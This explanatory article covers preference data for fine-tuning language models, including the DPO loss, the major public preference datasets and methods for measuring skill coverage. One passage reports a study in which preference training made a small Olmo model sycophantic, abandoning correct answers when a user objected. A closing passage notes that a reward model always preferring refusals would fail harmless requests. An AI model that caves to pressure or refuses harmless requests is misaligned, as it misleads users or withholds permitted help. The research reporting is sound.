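# The composition and coverage of preference data for fine-tuning language models

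## What preference data are and how a model learns from them

Preference data are records of comparisons between answers. Each record, called a preference pair, holds a prompt and two answers, with the better one marked chosen and the worse one marked rejected. Developers train language models on tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs, usually once the models can follow instructions, to make their answers more like the chosen ones. The marks may come from a paid annotator, a judge model (a language model that rates answers in place of a person) or a simple rule.

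The composition of a preference dataset is its mix of prompts, the models that wrote its answers, and the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. Its coverage is the range of abilities and answers that the pairs span. The leading AI companies keep their preference data private, so outsiders cannot study its composition or coverage. In November 2024, none of the top 50 models on ChatBotArena, a public site where users vote between models' answers, had released the data from its later training, according to *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from a few open projects, especially the Tülu 3, Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory.

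### One pair and its place in training

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish, with each sentence starting with the letter g. The chosen poem opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule throughout. The rejected one opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and ignores it. GPT-4.5-Preview wrote both poems, one from a prompt with the rule and one from a prompt without it. A developer then pairs both poems with the prompt that includes the rule, so nobody has to judge the poetry. Lambert adds that the rejected poem is also of lower quality, so a pair built to teach one instruction also contains a difference in quality.

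The "chosen" answer is better than the alternative but not necessarily correct. A model can still learn from the comparison when both answers are wrong. The label is also coarse. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but early work at Anthropic reduced those marks to better or worse before training, and this remains common.

Preference training usually comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert and colleagues introduced with Tülu 3. In SFT, the model imitates example answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In RLVR, the model writes its own answers to tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code with tests, and training makes the successful answers more likely. *STAIF* (2026), a paper on following complex instructions,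 defines the checker as a function V(x, y) that returns 0 or 1 for a prompt x and an answer y. RLVR requires a task with a checkable result, but no rejected answer or opinion about quality.

Scores from the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, suggest what each stage contributes. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares chat answers with those of a reference model, it scored 30.4 after SFT, 49.8 after preference training and 51.4 after RLVR. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the scores were 63.4, 59.9 and 67.3. Preference training produced nearly all of the gain in chat but lowered the math score by a few points, and RLVR then raised it above its SFT level. These results come from one model trained in one order, and the stages interact. In *Research in the Wild*, a talk on how they brought preference research into Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert (2026) describe one SFT model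 that scored below another but well above it after both had preference training.

### From comparisons to scores

A pair records only which answer won. To train on it, a developer needs a formula that connects wins to numbers, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If the strength is written as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes

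P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The RLHF Book, the web edition of Lambert's textbook, points out that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. For example, scores of 1 and 3 give the same probability as scores of 101 and 103.

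The model is convenient but false in known ways. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists such circular preferences among the problems with the data, along with preferences that drift during labelling and depend on framing. It adds that a single number combines helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A blunt correct answer and a friendly wrong one are therefore scored on the same scale, and the mix of pairs in the dataset determines which scores higher.

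To train a reward model with this formula, the developer takes a language model, often the one that SFT produced, and adds a small output layer so that the model returns one score, r, for a prompt and an answer. For each pair, training reduces the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model scores the chosen answer 1 and the rejected answer 3, it gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.12, and the loss is 2.13. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 0.13. Developers commonly make a single pass over the pairs, because further passes lead the model to memorise them.

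In the older recipe, reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximize the reward model's score for its answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explained in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It also stops the language model from giving only a few high-scoring answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that made this recipe standard, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, according to Lambert.

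### The DPO loss, term by term

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. They began with the same goal, high reward minus a penalty for drift, and used the fact that it has an exact solution. The ideal model π takes the probability that the starting model π₀ gives to each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

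π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the rescaling term, a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which nobody can compute in practice. But the equation also runs backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the two models: r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), with y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one:

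loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

- π(y⁺|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole chosen answer, the product of its probabilities for each token.
- π₀(y⁺|x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model, gives to the same text.
- The logarithm of their ratio measures how far training has moved that answer. It is zero at the start, positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely.
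- β sets how much a given movement counts.
- The difference between the two β-weighted terms is the margin. σ turns it into a probability that the chosen answer wins, and −log turns that probability into a loss.

In an example with β = 0.1, training has brought the log-ratio to +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is now about seven times as likely as before training, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5, which gives a probability of about 0.62 and a loss of about 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69. The table compares this case with two others.

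| Situation (β = 0.1) | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Both fall, rejected falls further | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Movement in the wrong direction | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |

Over an answer of 200 tokens, a log-ratio of +2 raises the probability of each token by only about 1% on average. A large β keeps the model near its starting point because the loss becomes small after less movement. With β at 0.5, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of only 0.08, so moving further would reduce the loss very little. Each pair also has less influence as the model learns to order it correctly, because its weight in the update is β times one minus the probability in the table.

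The two middle rows have the same loss, although in one of them the chosen answer has become less likely. In *Lecture 6* of the course that goes with the textbook, Lambert shows this happening in a real run on a small Olmo model, where the margin widened while the probability of the chosen answers drifted down. DPO widens the margin between chosen and rejected answers, and it can do so without making the model produce more answers like the chosen ones.

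The model learns whatever differs between chosen and rejected answers across many pairs, whether or not anyone intended it, because what the answers have in common mostly cancels. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this clearly in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They trained the SFT version of a small Olmo 3 model on pairs in which one large model wrote every chosen answer and one much smaller model wrote every rejected answer. Then they asked the trained model factual questions, objected to its correct answers, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. It switched 35% of the time, against about 12% before preference training. When they swapped the labels but kept the same texts, it switched 0.6% of the time. On the full Olmo 3 preference set, SFT on the chosen answers raised the rate less than half as much as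 DPO did.

The two methods also differ in their effect on test scores. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on the chosen answers from its reasoning model's preference set lowered results on every evaluation task, while DPO on the same answers paired with the rejected ones raised performance.

### Skill coverage and response coverage

"Coverage" has two meanings in work on preference data. Skill coverage is how far a dataset's prompts and pairs span the abilities the model is meant to have. Response coverage is how far the answers compared in the dataset span the answers the trained model might give.

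A breakdown of a training mix can show which skills the preference data leave out. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces one for an Olmo 3 mix, which lists 302,406 SFT examples and 30,248 preference pairs for general chat from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. For tool use, meaning calls to outside programs such as a search engine, it lists 227,579 SFT examples and no preference pairs. Preference training may still change how such a model uses tools, but only as a side effect of pairs about other things. Counting prompts can also overstate a dataset's coverage. If both answers to a coding question contain working code and differ only in how politely they explain it, the pair counts as coding data but teaches the model about politeness instead.

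Response coverage depends on the model as well as the dataset, so pairs that cover one model's likely responses may not cover another's. DPO computes its loss on the two stored responses in each pair, and the model generates no responses of its own during training. If the model is prone to a kind of wrong answer that the writers of the stored responses would not have given, no pair directly penalizes it. That answer may even become more likely, because probability removed from the stored responses must shift to other responses. Reinforcement learning is less prone to this problem because it scores new responses that the model generates during training. Lambert cites DPO's reliance on a fixed dataset as a reason for its slightly lower performance ceiling.

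Developers improve skill coverage and response coverage in different ways. Adding prompts on new subjects widens skill coverage. Response coverage improves when the answers come from the model being trained or a recent version of it, called on-policy data. A developer could take prompts on every subject, have two outside models answer them, and get a dataset with wide skill coverage whose answers look little like the trained model's own. Thousands of samples from the trained model on cooking questions alone would be on-policy but cover few skills. Rafailov and colleagues assumed in their basic recipe that both answers came from the starting model. For borrowed datasets where that model was unavailable, they first trained a stand-in on the chosen answers to narrow the mismatch. Lambert regards on-policy data as important but concedes that the need for it "is not well documented".

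### Where preference training stands in 2026

In 2024, the standard open recipe was SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how the recipe has changed since. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model made large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems the centre of the process. During 2026, several developers, including Xiaomi, DeepSeek and NVIDIA, trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then merged their skills into one model. In this merging stage, the final model writes its own answers and the relevant specialist corrects them token by token. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the training stages after pretraining, mostly reinforcement learning, grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined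 computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

DPO is still used, but in a smaller role. Olmo 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 use it, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 combines it with a related method. Lambert thinks that DPO leads to a good model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. DPO still helped Olmo 3, since RLVR gave better overall results when it started from the DPO model than from the SFT model.

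Preference pairs also matter outside DPO, because many requests have no answer that a program can check. DeepSeek R1's last training stage combined verifiable rewards with reward models trained on preferences, and current reinforcement learning relies heavily on judge models for tasks without checkable answers. Only the companies that train the latest closed models know how much human-labelled and AI-labelled preference data those models use.

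## What the published preference datasets contain

Most research on preference data relies on a handful of public datasets, and many of the prompts in the newer ones come from the older ones. The datasets differ in where their prompts come from, which models wrote the answers, and who or what judged which answer was better. Since 2022, language models have replaced people as the judges in most large open datasets, although NVIDIA still pays people to do this.

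### From human raters to judge models

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, records live conversations between paid crowdworkers and Anthropic's models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how workers typed a message, saw two answers and picked one to continue from, producing about four comparisons in a typical conversation. To collect helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any "purely text-based" task and chose the better answer. To collect harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer. Most of the answers came from models with 52 billion parameters. The result was about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

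Anthropic largely left the workers to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Early on, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. When Anthropic's researchers labelled some 320 of the same pairs, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. Workers did little fact-checking and often preferred answers containing links that did not work. Each harmlessness conversation continued from the more harmful answer, so it tends to become more harmful as it goes on. Bai and colleagues thought this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to continue from the better answer.

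In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a language model's judgements for harmlessness. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues extended AI labelling to general chat. They took 63,967 prompts from six public collections and had four models answer each one, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 down to the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, so that answers in a similar style would vary in quality. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. Cui and colleagues count 340,025 pairs of answers, a little over five of the possible six per prompt.

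In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 graded some of its own answers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, point out that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. They add that its labels can be only as good as its judgement, and that it picks the better answer 86% of the time on RewardBench, a test for reward models. Businesses that train on UltraFeedback also take a legal risk, because several AI companies forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models.

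NVIDIA's HelpSteer series avoids both problems by using human annotators and models whose licences permit commercial use. The number of annotators grew from 200 for the original HelpSteer in 2023 to about 1,000 for HelpSteer2 and more than 6,400 for HelpSteer3-Preference. In the original HelpSteer, a single model wrote all the answers and one person rated each. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's own models wrote 86% of the answers, an outside model wrote 8% and people wrote 6%. At least three annotators rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

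In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), using more annotators did not at first increase agreement. The paper measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Early helpfulness ratings scored 0.465. Clearer guidelines, extra reviews and the removal of unreliable annotators raised this to 0.706, and dropping the pairs on which annotators still differed widely raised it to 0.791. In total, the team and its contractor discarded about half of all annotations. The final figure is partly a result of the last filter, which also removes prompts on which careful people disagree.

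HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 pairs, with answers from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. About 46% of the pairs are general, 22% coding, 20% multilingual and 12% science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Annotators needed a relevant degree for the STEM questions, software engineering experience for the code and fluency for the other languages. They could search the internet but not use language models. Scale AI supplied the annotators for everything except the multilingual part, and these annotators mostly gave firm verdicts. The multilingual annotators, supplied by a second company, Translated, gave many more verdicts close to a tie. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the two companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Either way, a verdict of "slightly better" may not mean the same thing throughout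 the dataset.

The Allen Institute for AI instead automated the whole process for Tülu 3. According to a slide in the RLHF Book, a pool of 22 models, including Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, wrote the answers, and GPT-4o also judged them. Some pairs include an answer from Tülu's own SFT model, which makes the data partly on-policy. The team also took the prompts from HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and a third dataset, and replaced the original answers and labels with new ones generated the same way. According to *Tülu 3*, the new versions produced better models than the originals. This shows that a developer could get good results without paying annotators, but not that GPT-4o judges better than people, since the answers changed along with the labels.

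For part of a later preference dataset, Dolci Instruct DPO, the institute also dropped the judge. It used a large model's answer as the chosen one and a small model's answer as the rejected one, without comparing the two.

### The main datasets compared

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes two other datasets that open projects often use. The ORPO mix, named after a training method related to DPO, contains 44,218 pairs. Labonne assembled it in 2024 from existing datasets, keeping only pairs whose chosen answer reached a minimum score. Code-Preference-Pairs, by Vezora, has more than 55,000 pairs of programs. The chosen program works and includes explanatory comments, while the rejected one has unmarked bugs inserted. Because the programs also differ in their comments, a model could learn to write more comments as well as to avoid bugs.

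| Dataset | Prompts | Answers | Labels | Size | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Crowdworkers in live chats | Anthropic models | Crowdworkers | About 162,000 comparisons | Helpful and harmless chat |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | Six public collections | 17 models | GPT-4 | 63,967 prompts; 340,025 pairs | General chat |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Over 95% from ShareGPT | Mostly NVIDIA models | At least three people per answer | 10,681 pairs | Reward models |
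| ORPO mix (2024) | Existing preference datasets | Various models | Inherited, with a minimum score | 44,218 pairs | General preference training |
| Code-Preference-Pairs (2024) | Several coding collections | Synthetic code | Inserted bugs | Over 55,000 pairs | Finding and fixing bugs |
| Tülu 3 mixture, 8B version (2024) | SFT prompts, WildChat, UltraFeedback and others | Pool of 22 models, plus Tülu's SFT model | Mostly GPT-4o | 272,898 pairs | DPO for a general model |
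| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | ShareGPT and WildChat | 17 models | Three to five people per pair | 40,476 pairs | Reward models for more tasks and languages |
| Dolci Instruct DPO (2025) | 23 sources | Qwen3, GPT and other models | Model size or a GPT judge | 259,922 pairs | DPO for Olmo 3 Instruct |

The size column mixes units. UltraFeedback's 340,025 pairs cover fewer than 64,000 prompts, while Dolci's prompt count includes each of its 259,922 pairs separately. Tülu 3 has a separate mixture of more than 330,000 pairs for its 70-billion-parameter model.

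Djuhera and colleagues built UltraMix, another 2025 release, entirely from existing pairs selected from the Tülu 3 mixture, the ORPO mix, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and Code-Preference-Pairs. It is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 mixture, so it contains about 190,000 pairs.

### What the prompts include and leave out

Many prompts come from real conversations. ShareGPT has about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, ending in April 2023, and WildChat has about a million, ending in April 2024. Both show what people ask a chatbot, including vague and repetitive requests. The Olmo 3 team capped WildChat at 35% of its prompt mix, explaining in a footnote that anyone who read WildChat prompts for a month would do the same.

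Conversations this old also reflect what chatbots could do at the time. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that ShareGPT's users kept their requests in other languages simple because early ChatGPT handled those languages poorly. HelpSteer3-Preference also follows ShareGPT's balance of languages. Its multilingual part covers 13 languages, but not Arabic or Hindi. Chinese makes up 30% of that part, and Korean, French and Spanish about 10% each. Python accounts for 38% of the coding part, and the languages used to build web pages for 23%.

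UltraFeedback supplements ShareGPT with prompts that few chat users would write. It includes tasks from FLAN, a large collection of language exercises, and from TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit answers based on popular misconceptions. Both come with reference answers, which help a judge model assess whether an answer's confidence is justified. Another 20,000 prompts come from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, two collections of prompts written by language models.

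The first HelpSteer focused on business tasks such as summarizing a document or extracting facts from it, and its prompts average about 2,500 characters. HelpSteer2 switched to prompts from ShareGPT and added multi-turn conversations. Its prompts average about 700 characters. The older dataset could therefore be more relevant to a developer who wants a model to work with long documents, although its answers are shorter and come from a weaker model.

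Filtering has removed whole categories of prompts from some datasets. HelpSteer2's annotators were English speakers in the United States without coding expertise, so NVIDIA removed prompts in other languages and prompts containing code. HelpSteer3-Preference includes both, but NVIDIA filtered out potentially unsafe material, including requests for illegal content, profanity and personal information. A reward model trained only on HelpSteer3-Preference would therefore get few examples of requests that should be refused. HH-RLHF has tens of thousands of comparisons involving attempts to elicit harmful answers, but it is entirely in English, and its answers come from models now more than four years old.

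Combining these datasets adds less variety than their sizes suggest, because they share sources of prompts. UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3-Preference all include prompts from ShareGPT, and UltraFeedback's prompts reappear in the Tülu 3 mixture and in Dolci. NVIDIA took the general and technical prompts for HelpSteer3-Preference from WildChat to avoid overlap with HelpSteer2, but WildChat is also a major source for Tülu 3 and Dolci. The answers are usually new each time, so a repeated prompt can still produce a different comparison, but it doesn't widen the range of things people ask about.

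### Inside Dolci Instruct DPO

Dolci Instruct DPO is the preference dataset for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version of Olmo 3 that answers without first writing out its reasoning. For some prompts, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one fiftieth the size, wrote the rejected one. For others, several models wrote answers and a GPT judge compared them. The Olmo 3 team always included weak models in this group and used the worst answer as the rejected one.

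The 10,000 multi-turn pairs start from prompts in the Tülu 3 mixture. In half of them, a language model generated follow-up requests. In the other half, related questions or paraphrases of the original prompt serve as the earlier turns. The two versions of a conversation differ only in the final answer, so the label applies only to that answer. The team kept only chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens, to limit length bias, the tendency of chosen answers to be longer.

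*Olmo 3* lists the number of prompts from each source for both SFT and preference training. The table below groups those sources by subject. "Exact instructions" are requests with precise requirements, such as a word limit.

| Subject or source | Preference pairs | Share of pairs | SFT examples | Share of SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact instructions | 41,724 | 16% | 136,833 | 6% |
| Coding | 41,647 | 16% | 328,614 | 15% |
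| Science | 35,008 | 13% | 103,825 | 5% |
| WildChat | 30,248 | 12% | 302,406 | 14% |
| Mathematics | 27,089 | 10% | 269,937 | 13% |
| Safety | 26,671 | 10% | 110,295 | 5% |
| UltraFeedback | 22,303 | 9% | 0 | 0% |
| FLAN | 16,120 | 6% | 89,981 | 4% |
| Multi-turn | 10,000 | 4% | 0 | 0% |
| Multilingual | 6,523 | 3% | 99,987 | 5% |
| Other small sources | 2,589 | 1% | 12,201 | 1% |
| Logic puzzles and verifiable reasoning | 0 | 0% | 470,454 | 22% |
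| Tool use | 0 | 0% | 227,579 | 11% |
| Total | 259,922 | 100% | 2,152,112 | 100% |

There are about eight SFT examples for every preference pair overall, but the ratio is three to one for exact instructions and 15 to one for multilingual prompts. Science and safety each make up at least twice as large a share of the preference pairs as of the SFT examples. SciRIFF, a science source, supplies more preference prompts than SFT prompts.

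About a third of the SFT examples cover tool use, logic puzzles and other reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and the same sources have no preference pairs for these subjects. Developers can train models on many of the reasoning tasks with RLVR instead.

The categories are also narrower than their names suggest. At least 69% of the coding pairs come from two Python-only sources, the larger of which consists of algorithm problems. About 80% of the mathematics pairs reuse synthetic problems written for Tülu 3. Three quarters of the science pairs come from a single collection of science questions. The safety pairs are more evenly spread, with about 12,000 each from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak and 2,203 from CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should not simply comply with.

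These figures group prompts by source, which is only a rough guide to their subject. If a WildChat user asked for help with a spreadsheet formula, the pair counts as WildChat, not coding. UltraFeedback's 22,303 prompts range from trivia to essay writing. The share of coding or mathematics in Dolci could therefore be higher than it appears in the table, and a developer would have to classify each prompt to find out.

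### What laboratories have disclosed

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic hoped that releasing preference data such as HH-RLHF could become "a standard practice", but most large developers did not follow. In June 2024, Wang, Dong and colleagues noted that Meta had disclosed only that Llama 2 used more than a million comparisons. For Llama 3, Meta had by then given only a combined figure of 10 million examples for SFT and preference modelling, so outsiders could not tell how many were preferences.

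The million comparisons collected for Llama 2 are about four times as many as in Dolci Instruct DPO and 25 times as many as in HelpSteer3-Preference. The newer open datasets may have better answers and cleaner labels, but they are much smaller than what a large company was already collecting several years ago.

NVIDIA discloses more in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which reports that the reward model for a family of reasoning models was trained on 82,000 pairs. About 10,000 came from HelpSteer2 and 40,000 from HelpSteer3, which leaves roughly 32,000 from in-house work. NVIDIA built additional pairs by reversing the usual arrangement, with a weaker model writing the good answer and a stronger model writing the bad one. One way to get a bad answer from a strong model was to give it a slightly different prompt, so that it fluently answered the wrong question. NVIDIA found that without such steps,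 the reward model could too easily tell the good answers from the bad ones. The in-house pairs do not come with the same breakdown by subject that Dolci has.

Hiring offers some indirect evidence about the closed laboratories. Wang, Zeng and colleagues noted in May 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still recruiting human specialists to label data, directly or through contractors, even though they had the strongest models available to do the job. This suggests that the companies still thought expert judgement was worth paying for. It is unclear how much of the work involved comparing answers, since specialists also write example answers and check solutions.

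Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the closed laboratories' preference data covers each subject, or whether it fills the gaps in the open datasets. OpenAI or Anthropic may have large collections of tool-use comparisons, or may train tool use entirely by other means. The composition of Dolci is not evidence for either possibility.

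## How the coverage of skills is measured

Developers have four main ways to check which skills a preference dataset covers. They can count its prompts by source, have a judge model label each prompt, compare the text of the prompts, or train a reward model on the pairs and test it one skill at a time. Only the reward model test depends on the answers and on which one the dataset marks as better.

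### Labelling prompts by task

Counting prompts by source, as in the breakdown of Dolci, is cheap but gives only a rough idea of their subjects.

Djuhera and colleagues had a judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, label every prompt in five public datasets. They found that 13.4% of UltraFeedback's prompts involve coding and 3.6% involve mathematics. The source count for Dolci had 41,647 coding prompts and 27,089 mathematics prompts. If Dolci's 22,303 UltraFeedback prompts have the same mix as UltraFeedback as a whole, that count was roughly right, missing about 3,000 coding prompts and 800 mathematics prompts.

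The labels follow Magpie, a framework that sorts prompts into twelve task categories. The judge also rated each prompt's difficulty, from "very easy" to "very hard", and its clarity and specificity, from "very poor" to "excellent". A separate reward model then scored both answers. The table gives the category shares for four of the datasets. The fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, contains only coding tasks.

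| Task category | Tülu 3 mixture | UltraFeedback | ORPO mix | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 38.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| Mathematics | 16.7% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 3.3% |
| Coding and debugging | 12.4% | 13.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Creative writing | 9.8% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning | 9.1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Advice seeking | 3.1% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Brainstorming | 2.1% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% |
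| Data analysis | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Planning | 1.9% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Editing | 1.6% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Role playing | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Information seeking, which includes requests for facts, explanations and summaries, is the largest category in all four datasets. Planning, editing and role playing each make up 1% to 6%. Role playing is a much larger share of HelpSteer2 than of the Tülu 3 mixture, but the Tülu 3 mixture has more role-playing pairs (about 4,100, compared with about 540) because it is a larger dataset.

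Djuhera and colleagues suggest that, at least in mathematics, the number of pairs matters more than their share of the dataset. The Tülu 3 mixture has about 45,600 mathematics pairs, against 12,800 in the ORPO mix, and they report that it produces better results in mathematics. Their scores only partly support this. A Llama model scored 22.7 on MATH when trained on the Tülu 3 mixture and 20.4 when trained on the ORPO mix, but on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it scored 79.5 with Tülu 3 and 82.0 with ORPO. A Qwen model showed the same pattern.

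The paper also gives two inconsistent breakdowns of the Tülu 3 mixture. The table above uses the appendix figures, which match the discussion in the main text. But a table in the main text gives information seeking as 48.6% instead of 38.3%, mathematics as 5.3% instead of 16.7%, and reasoning as 19.0% instead of 9.1%. The paper does not explain the difference. The appendix figures seem more reliable because they cover all twelve categories and add up to 100%.

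The conflict affects one of the paper's arguments. Djuhera and colleagues concluded that the first version of UltraMix, the mixture they built from these labels, had lost too many information-seeking prompts. Their share fell from 48.6% to 28.5% in the main text's table, but only from 38.3% to 31.4% in the appendix. Djuhera and colleagues released their labels, so anyone can recount them.

The judge rated most prompts "medium" or "hard" in difficulty. It rated the quality of more than 75% of the prompts "good" or "excellent" in every dataset except HelpSteer2, where it rated 35% "average" or worse. Many of these lower-rated prompts lack context or leave the user's aim unclear. Nearly all of HelpSteer2's prompts come from real ChatGPT conversations, so the low ratings may reflect how people write to chatbots. Removing such prompts would make the dataset tidier but might leave the model with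 too few vague requests to learn from.

A list of categories can reveal gaps only in the skills it includes. Magpie's twelve categories do not include tool use, exact instructions or requests that a model should refuse. A request for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with g would probably count as creative writing, although the preference pair teaches the model to follow a rule. Dolci's exact-instruction pairs would likewise be hidden in other categories.

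The judge's mistakes also distort small categories more than large ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 prompts involve role playing. If the judge labels 18 of them correctly but also puts 3% of the other prompts in that category, it reports about 47 role-playing prompts, or 4.7% instead of 2%, and most of them don't belong there. The difference between 1.5% and 5.1% in the table could therefore be partly due to labelling errors, even though the same judge labelled every dataset.

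### Comparing prompts by their text

Developers can also group similar prompts without choosing categories in advance. A model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. A clustering program groups prompts whose embeddings are close together, and a person or a judge model reads a sample from each group and names it. This can reveal subjects that nobody thought to list. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) used a simple version, plotting the embeddings of its prompts in two dimensions and colouring them by type of question.

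Other methods reduce the whole dataset to one diversity score. The Vendi Score starts with a table of the similarities between all the prompts, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and divides it by the number of prompts. The eigenvalues of this table, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, add up to 1 and measure how much of the data lies in each independent direction. The score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ),

which is roughly the number of different prompts in the dataset. A thousand copies of one prompt score 1. A thousand prompts made up of ten unrelated questions, each repeated 100 times, score 10.

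*emb-diversity* (2026), which presents a tool for computing such scores, tested them on samples of 1,000 short texts. The Vendi Score rose as the samples broadened from news alone to a mix that included research abstracts and YouTube text. However, the test added domains in order from least to most varied, so some of the increase may have come from variety within the later domains.

Diversity scores are less dependable on real data. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) compared 21 measures and found that more of them behaved unexpectedly on natural text. Changing the embedding model could also change how the measures ranked datasets, even when both models were designed to capture meaning. As expected, a model designed to capture writing style did not detect differences in meaning.

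Even a reliable diversity score would not show which skills are missing. *Anyprefer* (2025) used a diversity score to compare 500 examples from its own dataset of image and text preferences with 500 from an older dataset, and concluded that its own was more diverse. Even if that is true, the older dataset could cover some important skill better. Text similarity also tends to depend more on subject than on skill. A request to debug a Python program may be rated as similar to a request for a joke about Python, while two requests for a 50-word summary may be rated as very different because one is about tax and the other about whales. Some researchers instead sort preference pairs by a model's internal features, mostly to find unintended lessons in the data.

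### Testing a reward model one skill at a time

The remaining method is to train a reward model on the dataset and measure, for each skill, how often the model gives the best answer the highest score. A low rate for a skill may mean that the pairs are poor training data for it, even if the dataset has plenty of prompts about that skill.

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used test of this kind. It has 2,985 prompts in four groups (chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning), according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). RM-Bench followed later that year with 1,327 prompts. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that its safety prompts include 284 harmful requests, where the right answer is a refusal, and 157 that only sound harmful, such as "How to kill an enemy in Video Game?" Separate scores are useful because a reward model that always preferred refusals would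 score 64% on the two sets combined but 0% on the harmless requests.

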